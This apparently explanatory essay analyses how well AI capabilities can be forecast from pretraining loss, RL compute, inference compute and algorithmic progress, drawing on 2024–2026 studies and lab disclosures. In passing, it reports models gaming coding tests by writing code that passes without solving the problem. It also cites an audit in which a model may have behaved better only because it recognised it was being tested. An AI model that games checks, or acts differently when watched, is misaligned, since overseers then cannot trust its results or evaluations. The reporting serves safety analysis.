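David Owen of Epoch AI ran a broader back-test in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). He took results from eleven model designs, spanning a factor of 100,000 in training compute, hid the larger models and predicted their scores from the smaller ones. Across a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-Bench, and 18 points for individual tasks. The combined score is more predictable because averaging over many tasks smooths out jumps that happen at different times.

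Many developers forecast in two stages, predicting loss from compute and then score from loss. Meta did this for Llama 3 in 2024. It used small runs to predict the flagship model's loss on the correct answers to a test of school science questions, then converted that loss to accuracy using an S-shaped curve fitted partly to its older Llama 2 models. The flagship used several thousand times more compute than the largest of the small runs and scored slightly better than predicted.

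In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (December 2025), Krajewski and colleagues at Apple argued for skipping the middle stage because errors in the two stages compound. They fitted a power law relating the logarithm of accuracy directly to compute, with the ratio of tokens to parameters held fixed. On several popular tests, this extrapolated better than the two-stage method. Their models had up to 17 billion parameters and were trained on up to 350 billion tokens, so even a run combining both maximums would have used only about 1/500 of GPT-4's compute.

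In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that scores improved predictably on only 39% of tasks. On the rest, performance stayed flat, jumped, got worse or followed no clear pattern. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also make a predictable task unpredictable.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the training recipe and chose popular tests that models of that size can already partly do, while Lourie and colleagues counted every task in the data, whether or not it had a trend. A developer who wants to know whether next year's model will do a particular new thing is usually in a situation closer to the one Lourie and colleagues studied, because the interesting tasks are the ones that current models fail.

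*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (February 2026) avoids part of the problem by predicting what a given compute budget can achieve instead of what a particular model will score. It uses thousands of published results to estimate a capability boundary for each benchmark, the score that only the best models with a given amount of pretraining compute reach. Most of the S-shaped boundaries fitted to earlier models also fit later models well. But the boundary for mathematical reasoning kept rising, so a forecast from the earlier models would have been too low on the skill where progress has since been most striking.

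### Two convenient rules that mix compute with time

Epoch AI reports that each tenfold increase in training compute goes with a score about 12 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. In a similar regression on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks models can complete, each tenfold increase goes with a horizon about five times longer. Both figures are tempting to apply to next year's models.

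Both compare models from different years, though, and later models had better methods and more reinforcement learning as well as more compute. On the trend up to May 2024, the compute used in training runs grew tenfold every 17 to 20 months. METR first estimated, in 2025, that time horizons doubled about every seven months, which would make them five to seven times as long over the same period. Because compute and time horizons rose together, a regression on compute would give almost the same result whether compute caused all of the growth in time horizons or none of it.

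The GPQA rule also approximates an S-shaped curve with a straight line. Guessing on a four-option test gives a score of about 25%, and a model that already scores 95% cannot gain another 12 points. At best, the rule describes the middle of the curve during the years in the data.

### What OpenAI disclosed

Until late 2026, outsiders had to study these questions with small models or benchmark scores, because the leading laboratories kept their losses secret. On 22 November OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with a chart of pretraining losses from GPT-3.5 onwards. The losses were measured on a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

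GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in writing before answering, which later made reasoning models possible. OpenAI also gave its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and began getting groundbreaking results when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 40% with GPT-4 and 47% with the model that solved the problems.

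Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability is about 50%. He doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. It also wasn't clear in advance that the earlier abilities would appear at the losses they did.

In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's loss on the chart was little different from GPT-4's, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, OpenAI's losses barely improved until GPT-5.3, then dropped steeply. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an internal model of November 2026 reached 0.732, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.17 in roughly a year, more than twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. At that pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in another two or three months.

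OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI doing the research, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Pachocki thinks a burst of discoveries like the one in mathematics could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He therefore proposed that laboratories agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough.

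He argues for using loss as a yardstick because developers have long measured it in much the same way, whereas a test that suited GPT-2 would be useless now. Loss also reflects general improvement that nobody has thought to test for.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with loss measurements from his own company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he disagrees with using it as the basis for a limit.

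Anthropic's curve has a similar shape to OpenAI's. 机器之心 gives 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus a year later, and 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 by April 2026, and the best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, is at 0.237. Three unreleased models are lower or nearly as low. The one from November, at 0.225, is the most capable model Anthropic uses internally.

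Kaplan set these losses beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
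| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses look far lower than OpenAI's only because each company measures loss on its own test text and in its own units. The AECI scores are more comparable, but Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models as available to the public.

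o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI, though their losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. A limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Loss doesn't reflect these differences in capability because reinforcement learning raises skill without lowering pretraining loss. OpenAI's Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his measure.

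The OpenAI rows provide less independent evidence than they seem to. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o's base model, which is the model after pretraining alone. If so, the first three rows are essentially one pretrained model with increasing amounts of later training, and their losses could hardly have differed. They show that loss misses a great deal about what a model can do, but not whether a better base model gives a better product when the later training is equally good.

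Kaplan also objects that a developer under a limit could make its loss look worse on purpose and still sell an equally good product. It could, for instance, change how the learning rate falls at the end of the run or add a second training goal. Making a model look worse on a broad capability index is harder, because the developer must either weaken the product or lie about the results. A limit might also push laboratories towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

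He offers some early evidence on that last point. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the smallest scored worst for misaligned behaviour (3.19) and the largest scored best (2.67). But Kaplan concedes that the largest was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being observed. Anthropic wants to keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

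Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan concludes that loss now reflects a model's ability much better than total training compute does.

### How closely loss tracks the index

The seven Claude models from Fable 5 onwards allow a rough test of how well loss predicts AECI score. On a straight line fitted to them, each 0.01 reduction in loss corresponds to a gain of 5.6 AECI points, and every model is within 2.6 points of the line. That is a good fit, but it covers only one laboratory over six months. Even in this group, the August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score.

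The relationship does not hold for older models. At a loss of 0.279, the same line predicts an AECI of about 155, but the three Sonnet models scored 130 to 140.5. Applying the 2026 line to a 2024 model would overestimate its score by up to 25 points, because Anthropic's later training improved so much between those years. Projecting the line forward assumes that later training will keep improving at its 2026 pace.

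In the wider record, pretraining loss and capability scores have not always sped up together. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a speed-up in the best ECI scores to April 2024. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time. 机器之心 reports that in 2026 the loss began to fall 4 to 10 times faster, by METR's estimate, but the ECI showed no comparable acceleration.

The second mismatch has several possible explanations, which can't be separated using the published numbers. The benefit of a better base model may take time to show up in products, or the gains from reinforcement learning may have slowed as those from pretraining picked up. The index may also miss progress in the strongest models, since many of its tests are nearly solved. Or the models may have improved more on OpenAI's code than on everything else.

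The scales for prediction error and ability may not be suited to such a comparison. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens prediction error to reaction time in people, which correlates with intelligence, but not linearly. A fall in prediction error from 0.80 to 0.75 may not bring the same gain in skill as a fall from 0.90 to 0.85. If it doesn't, the appearance that prediction error began falling faster without ability improving faster could be partly an artifact of the scales.

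Kaplan, quoted in Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, says that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. This is a sensible way to use loss, but a model with low loss only becomes a capable product if the developer does the later training competently. The lower bound can therefore be well below what the best models with higher losses achieve, as GPT-4.5's score of 137 shows.

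### Tokenizers, private data and the unknown floor

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Longer tokens carry more information and are harder to predict, so a model can have a higher loss per token without being worse. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another from GPT-4o on, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. If it doesn't, and the new tokens are longer, pretraining improved more after GPT-4 than the flat stretch in the chart shows.

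There is a standard remedy, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested in response to the essay. Developers can report bits per byte, which spreads the loss over the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × bytes per token)

A model with a loss of 0.90 nats per token and an average token length of 3.5 bytes has a loss of 0.371 bits per byte. A model with a loss of 1.00 nats per token and an average token length of 4 bytes has a loss of 0.361 bits per byte, so it predicts text better despite its higher loss per token.

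The remedy works only if everyone uses the same test text. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test set and uses the same tokenizer, so it could report a comparable score for MAI-2 Base: 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Suleyman called this a special case. Other laboratories would need a shared test set that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI is unlikely to give competitors its private code. Mowshowitz argues that the lack of a shared test set matters little at first, because the change from one model to the next within a laboratory is more useful.

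Even within one laboratory, how well loss tracks general ability depends on the text used to measure it. Pachocki acknowledges that loss on code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models learned from. For recent models, loss on code might instead overstate general improvement, since it would fall faster than loss on other text if OpenAI has greatly increased the share of code in its training text. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole chart might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but doesn't rule it out, partly because OpenAI admits that its held-out data are limited. Publishing the same curve for ordinary prose would do much to settle the question.

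Models with a loss of 0.76 produced new mathematics, but this does not prove that the lower loss was the cause. Other things about the models were improving at the same time, including their reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues' small experiments make a causal link plausible because they varied loss while holding most other things fixed, but nobody has published such an experiment on frontier models.

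The hardest problem for a forecaster is estimating the lowest prediction error a model can reach. Some of OpenAI's code is inherently unpredictable, and the company doesn't know how much. Pachocki warns that as models approach that limit, loss will appear to improve more slowly, while each small improvement brings a larger gain in ability.

The uncertainty is large enough to change how the published curve should be read. Between GPT-4 and the internal model of November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 to 0.732. If the floor is 0.30, the reducible part fell by 29%, about what the scaling laws in the previous section predict from a tenfold increase in compute. If the floor is 0.60, it fell by 57%, which would take over a hundred times more compute with the methods held fixed. Those laws come from web text and may not carry over exactly to code. Still, the same two losses could reflect a modest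 advance or an enormous one, and outsiders cannot yet tell which floor is closer to the truth.

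## What more compute buys in reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI's o3 scores about 18 points higher than GPT-4o on the ECI, although the two models have almost the same pretraining loss. OpenAI got this gain by spending compute on RL after pretraining and by letting o3 reason at length before it answers. The gains from these two uses of compute need not follow the pretraining scaling law.

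### How reinforcement learning spends compute

RL repeats a cycle of attempts, grading and updates. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up for a model with 8 billion parameters. At each step the model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems, or 768 attempts, each up to about 14,000 tokens long. A program marks every final answer right or wrong. The training software then makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that scored above the average for their problem, and less likely to repeat the others. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25.

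If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, even though all 16 attempts used compute. RL therefore works best on problems the model solves some of the time. As the model improves, more problems become too easy for it to learn from. Khatri and colleagues got better results by dropping a problem once the model solved it in 90% of attempts.

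RL also gives the model very little feedback for the compute it uses. If every attempt ran to full length, each step would take 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to generate the attempts and train on them, and would produce 768 scores. The same compute could pretrain the model on about 15 million tokens, with a correction at every token.

The need for grading limits where developers can use the method. Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, told Patel in 2025 that it had conclusively worked only in mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check the answer. Even in programming, models sometimes cheat by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. An essay has no such check, and Douglas thought AI would probably help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work has more steps that someone can verify.

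In RL, unlike in pretraining, the model generates its own training data, so the data changes as the model improves. Its attempts also tend to get longer as it learns to reason. Its success rate cannot exceed 100%, whereas pretraining loss can keep falling towards its floor over many tenfold increases in compute.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues found that a power law fitted their results poorly, so they used an S-shaped curve:

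R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate on 1,000 held-out problems after the developer has used compute C on RL. R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For their best training recipe, ScaleRL, they estimated B at about 2. With that value, ten times more compute has these effects:

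| RL compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the possible gain achieved | Added by the tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.01% to 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1% to 50% | 49% |
| 0.32 to 3.2 | 9% to 91% | 82% |
| 1 to 10 | 50% to 99% | 49% |
| 10 to 100 | 99% to 99.99% | 1% |

A tenfold increase in pretraining compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, whatever the starting point. With RL, the same increase can produce most of the available gain or almost none, depending on where the developer starts on the RL scaling curve, so a forecaster needs to know that starting point.

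To test the curve, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the results up to 100,000. The later results were close to the prediction. The test also succeeded on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, where they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000. Three separate runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

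This is good evidence that RL can be predictable, but only over a short range. The forecasts covered a two- to threefold increase in compute, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. A run that stops well short of C_mid also gives little information about the ceiling.

The ceiling depends on the recipe and the model. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt and using more problems per step both slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Some recipes that led with little compute fell behind with more, so a developer who judges recipes by their early results may pick the wrong one.

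### Tests from 2026

Khatri and colleagues mostly measured success on problems like those in the training set. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such forecasts also work in other subjects. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and coding. They then fitted the S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps, and continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

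Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other model levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but much less reliable for individual tests of coding and planning. If the two formulas can diverge within a doubling of compute, the choice between them matters a great deal when forecasting the effect of a tenfold increase.

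Large developers have reported log-linear gains from RL training. Meta found that its Muse Spark model's success rate on training tasks grew with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and that the model also improved smoothly on tasks it had not seen. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL system for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to sustain the same kind of growth over many thousands of steps. But companies have more reason to publish successful runs than failed ones. Meta's chart also measures training in steps instead of FLOP. If attempts get longer during training, later steps use more compute, and the return on compute falls faster than the return on steps.

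Researchers also dispute whether RL teaches a model new skills or makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Cheng and colleagues let their models try each problem up to 1,024 times. After RL, the models usually succeeded more often on a single try, but in many cases, especially in mathematics, they solved fewer problems when given 1,024 tries at each. On a task called BoxNet, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

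The researchers also found that the average number of different strategies in the written solutions fell from 3.24 to 2.66 per question after RL. Yet 12.7% of the new solutions used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model could never have found these strategies. If RL mainly makes rare successes common, the pretrained model limits what RL can achieve, and developers will need better pretraining to keep making large gains. The evidence is mixed, but the larger model's advantage in the ScaleRL experiments also suggests such a limit.

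### From o1 to o3

The best-known tenfold increase in RL compute at the frontier was from OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) to its o3 (April 2025). OpenAI (2025) reported that, in scaling up RL, it had increased both training compute and reasoning during use by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains. Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks.

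In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, o1 has an ECI of 142.7 and o3 has 147.1, a gain of 4.4 points in four months. The time horizon measured by METR rose from 39 to 91 minutes, or 1.2 doublings. Both gains are substantial, but they roughly match the average pace since September 2024.

Besides being trained with more RL compute, o3 could reason for longer and had learned to use tools such as web search. It may also have had a better base model. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* guesses that OpenAI built the released o3 on GPT-4.1, but SemiAnalysis reports that o1 and o3 both came from GPT-4o. So the tenfold increase in RL compute probably accounts for only part of the 4.4 points.

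### How much RL compute buys per unit

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord argued that RL uses extra compute inefficiently. He relied mainly on charts OpenAI published with o1 and o3 of scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Letting o1 reason with 100 times more compute raised its score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. Training it with 100 times more RL compute raised its score from about 33% to 66%, or 16 points per tenfold increase. Scores continued to rise at a similar rate during o3's training.

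By this estimate, ten times more RL compute improves performance about as much as letting the model reason for three times as long. This is consistent with other charts, in which o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, and GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on two other tests.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Earlier studies had estimated that 100 times more training compute, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, improves performance as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, getting the same improvement through RL alone would take a million times more RL compute. This is the weakest part of the argument because it combines two rough conversion rates, and one of the earlier studies was about board games.

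Readers raised several objections under *How well does RL scale*, the version that Ord posted on a forum in October 2025. One pointed out that sparse feedback cannot by itself explain the shallow slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining for the same gain, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply on a logarithmic scale. Ord agreed that his explanation did not account for the shape of the curve.

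The two then found a better explanation, which is that attempts get longer during training. While DeepSeek trained its R1 model, the average attempt grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. This alone would halve the slope, and developers could recover some of the loss by keeping attempts short.

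The same reader expected the disadvantage to shrink as developers trained more on new problems and less on repeats of old ones. By Ord's figures, matching a tenfold increase in pretraining takes about 1,000 times more RL compute. The reader guessed the factor would be between 30 and 100, but neither estimate comes from a controlled experiment.

Another objection was that longer reasoning eventually stops improving performance, and that RL raises the level a model can reach before this happens. A model with little RL might never match one with much more, however long it reasoned. Ord accepted that RL makes longer reasoning useful, and had estimated that RL let one early Claude reasoning model use about 30 times more tokens productively. But the developer pays for RL once and for those extra tokens every time someone uses the model. Another reply was that RL can teach skills that ordinary text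 does not contain, so developers may give it most of their compute even if it is inefficient by Ord's measure.

Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning from RL that used little compute, then smaller gains from additional compute. The best ECI scores kept rising at the same pace until at least June 2026. This doesn't show that RL kept producing gains, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses were falling quickly during the same period.

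### Longer reasoning at the time of use

A model that writes more before answering can break a problem into steps, check its work and start again after a mistake. A developer can also run many attempts in parallel and pick the best or most common answer. In the middle of a test's range, the score often grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens)

On AIME, *b* is about 30 percentage points, so each doubling adds about 9. A model that scores 50% with 5,000 tokens would score 59% with 10,000 and 80% with 50,000. The first 9 points take 5,000 extra tokens and the next 21 take 40,000. Ord notes that scores on some other tests rise more slowly or level off below 80%.

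The same model can therefore perform differently depending on how much compute it uses per task. In programming contests, OpenAI's o3-mini matched o1 when set to medium reasoning effort and beat it when set to high. The version of o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024 scored much higher on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI than the version it released the following April. AI Futures Project estimates that the December version used about 100 times more compute per task, but the two versions were also different models, so compute per task explains only part of the gap.

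OpenAI sells a "Pro" version of many of its models, which reasons for longer or runs more attempts. Epoch AI's scores show how much this adds:

| Model | ECI, standard | ECI, Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

GPT-5.4 Pro came out on 5 March 2026 and scored about the same as the standard GPT-5.5, so customers who paid for Pro's larger budget got that performance roughly seven weeks early. GPT-5.5 Instant, which is built for quick answers, scored 143.6. The 18-point gap between Instant and Pro equals more than 15 months of progress at the recent pace, although Instant may also have had different training.

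The benefit of the Pro version has grown since GPT-5. This fits the claim that RL makes longer reasoning more useful, but OpenAI may simply have given the later Pro versions more compute. Each score also has a margin of error of two or three points, so the pattern is only suggestive.

A forecast of next year's best score has to specify how much inference compute the model may use. Five of the 13 models in Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models are OpenAI Pro versions, which use more inference compute than the standard ones. They have not distorted the trend much, since Pro adds at most 3 points and the line rises by about 25 between September 2024 and June 2026. But standard models also reason for longer than they used to, and the trend line doesn't show how much of the rise comes from longer reasoning and how much from other improvements.

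### Why the first increases were cheap

A developer who multiplies RL compute by ten doesn't multiply the whole training bill by ten. The effect on the total depends on how large RL already is compared with pretraining:

| RL compute before, relative to pretraining | Total before | Total after a tenfold increase in RL | Rise in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09× |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8× |
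| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5× |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2× |

If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, the first tenfold increase in RL adds compute equal to 9% of the original pretraining run. The third adds nine times the compute of that run, almost as much as a new pretraining run ten times the size would use. Developers could increase RL tenfold several times while it was a small part of training, but they cannot repeat that once RL uses about as much compute as pretraining.

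AI Futures Project quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on RL was enough for huge gains, and that companies were quickly scaling up to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. According to Khatri and colleagues, RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI estimated about 10% for o3. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, though Epoch AI gives a range of 10% to 100%.

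Ord estimated that by late 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total training cost by nearly as much, which nobody could afford.

From then on, RL compute can grow only about as fast as a company's total compute, unless the company diverts compute from pretraining or from serving customers. OpenAI took four months to increase RL compute from o1's level to o3's. The same proportional increase would take around two years at a company whose total compute triples or quadruples each year.

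Longer reasoning is similarly limited by the price of each answer. Ord thinks most consumers, who pay about $1 a day, would accept at most about ten times more per question. After that, he expects reasoning to lengthen only as fast as the cost per token falls, which he estimates is about threefold a year. A reader replied that models able to do longer tasks will produce more valuable work, so customers will pay more. This seems more plausible for programming and research than for everyday questions.

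### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI scores rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared, against 6 for earlier models. It fitted one straight line to the 10 record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The second line was already almost 5 points above the first in September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, so the new models brought a jump worth about nine months of progress at the old pace, as well as faster progress afterwards.

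In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated when a speed-up most likely occurred, without assuming that reasoning models caused it. It found that the rate of progress rose from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the new rate to the old. A similar test on METR's time horizons found a 40% speed-up in October 2024. One likely reason the April date falls five months before o1-preview is that the method required the trend lines before and after the speed-up to meet. Because the fitted trend could not jump, it had to steepen earlier to reach the higher scores that followed.

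Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, to four measures of capability. The analysts repeatedly fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted the next six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. They showed a jump, followed by growth two to three times faster. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so it is unclear whether the pace rose once or is still rising.

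The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It tests whether models can solve unusual machine-learning problems in five attempts without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their RL at such conditions. However, there was only about a year of earlier data, so the analysis could easily have missed a speed-up. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where RL works best. Progress on work that is harder to check may have accelerated less.

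Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of RL, longer reasoning and other changes that came at about the same time. It also counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so its comparison of reasoning models with other models is partly a comparison of newer models with older ones.

The break makes older trends a poor basis for forecasts. Extending the non-reasoning line to June 2026 gives an ECI of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Nearly 5 points of this gap come from the jump, which forecasters should not expect every year, and the rest come from the steeper slope.

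The newer slope is a better starting point, but developers achieved at least part of it by raising RL from a very small share of training compute to a large one. Extending the line for another year means assuming that something else will make up for slower growth in RL compute. Better pretraining or better methods, including ones AI systems help find, could do so. Without them, the same tenfold increase in RL would take several times longer and cost far more than it did in 2025.

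## Separating the effect of compute from the effect of better methods

Developers have increased their compute and improved their methods at the same time, so a chart of model scores over the years shows the two effects combined. To predict the effect of ten times more compute, a forecaster has to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods.

Suppose that a model's ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute and of method efficiency:

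ability = *a* + *k* × log₁₀(F × A)

F is the training compute, and A is the factor by which current methods reduce the compute needed, relative to the methods of some earlier date. The forecaster wants to know *k*, the gain from ten times more compute with methods held fixed. Before reasoning models appeared, the best ECI scores rose by about 6 points a year, and the compute in frontier training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year. The value of *k* then depends on how fast methods were improving:

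| Assumed yearly gain from methods | Yearly growth in F × A | ECI points from ten times more compute (*k*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5× | 9.2 |
| 3× | 13.5× | 5.3 |
| 10× | 45× | 3.6 |

All the rows fit the trend equally well. More years of data wouldn't help tell them apart, as long as compute keeps growing and methods keep improving at a steady pace.

A developer could separate the two effects by training a model at this year's scale with last year's methods and comparing it with this year's model. But this would cost about as much as a new flagship model and produce a worse product, so developers extrapolate from smaller runs. Outsiders have to compare published models, and often can only estimate how much compute those models used.

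### Effective compute

Researchers combine compute and methods in a single unit, effective compute. A model's effective compute is the number of FLOP a developer would have needed to match its performance using the methods of a reference date.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A company trains its best model of 2025 with 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Using the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, the company calculates that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. Effective compute has therefore grown tenfold, with a factor of 3 from additional compute and a factor of 3.3 from better methods. On a logarithmic scale, additional compute accounts for 48% of the increase, since log₁₀(3) is 0.48.

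Estimates of growth in effective compute depend on the measure used to match models. Effective compute hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 as measured by pretraining loss, but it grew a great deal as measured by AECI.

Some improvements can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of compute. In the RL experiments of Khatri and colleagues, each training recipe had its own performance ceiling. If a new recipe takes a model above the old recipe's ceiling, no amount of compute would have let the old recipe match it.

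### Estimates of method progress

The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 language model results, published between 2012 and 2023, on two well-known bodies of test text, and fitted a scaling law in which methods become more efficient each year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means that methods became about 2.8 times as efficient each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

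The study also found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better methods had. The later trends are consistent with this finding. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold, effective compute grows nearly 13-fold, and growth in compute accounts for about 59% of that increase on a logarithmic scale. But the study measured only how well models predict text, and its data end before the first reasoning models, so it provides little evidence about improvements in RL.

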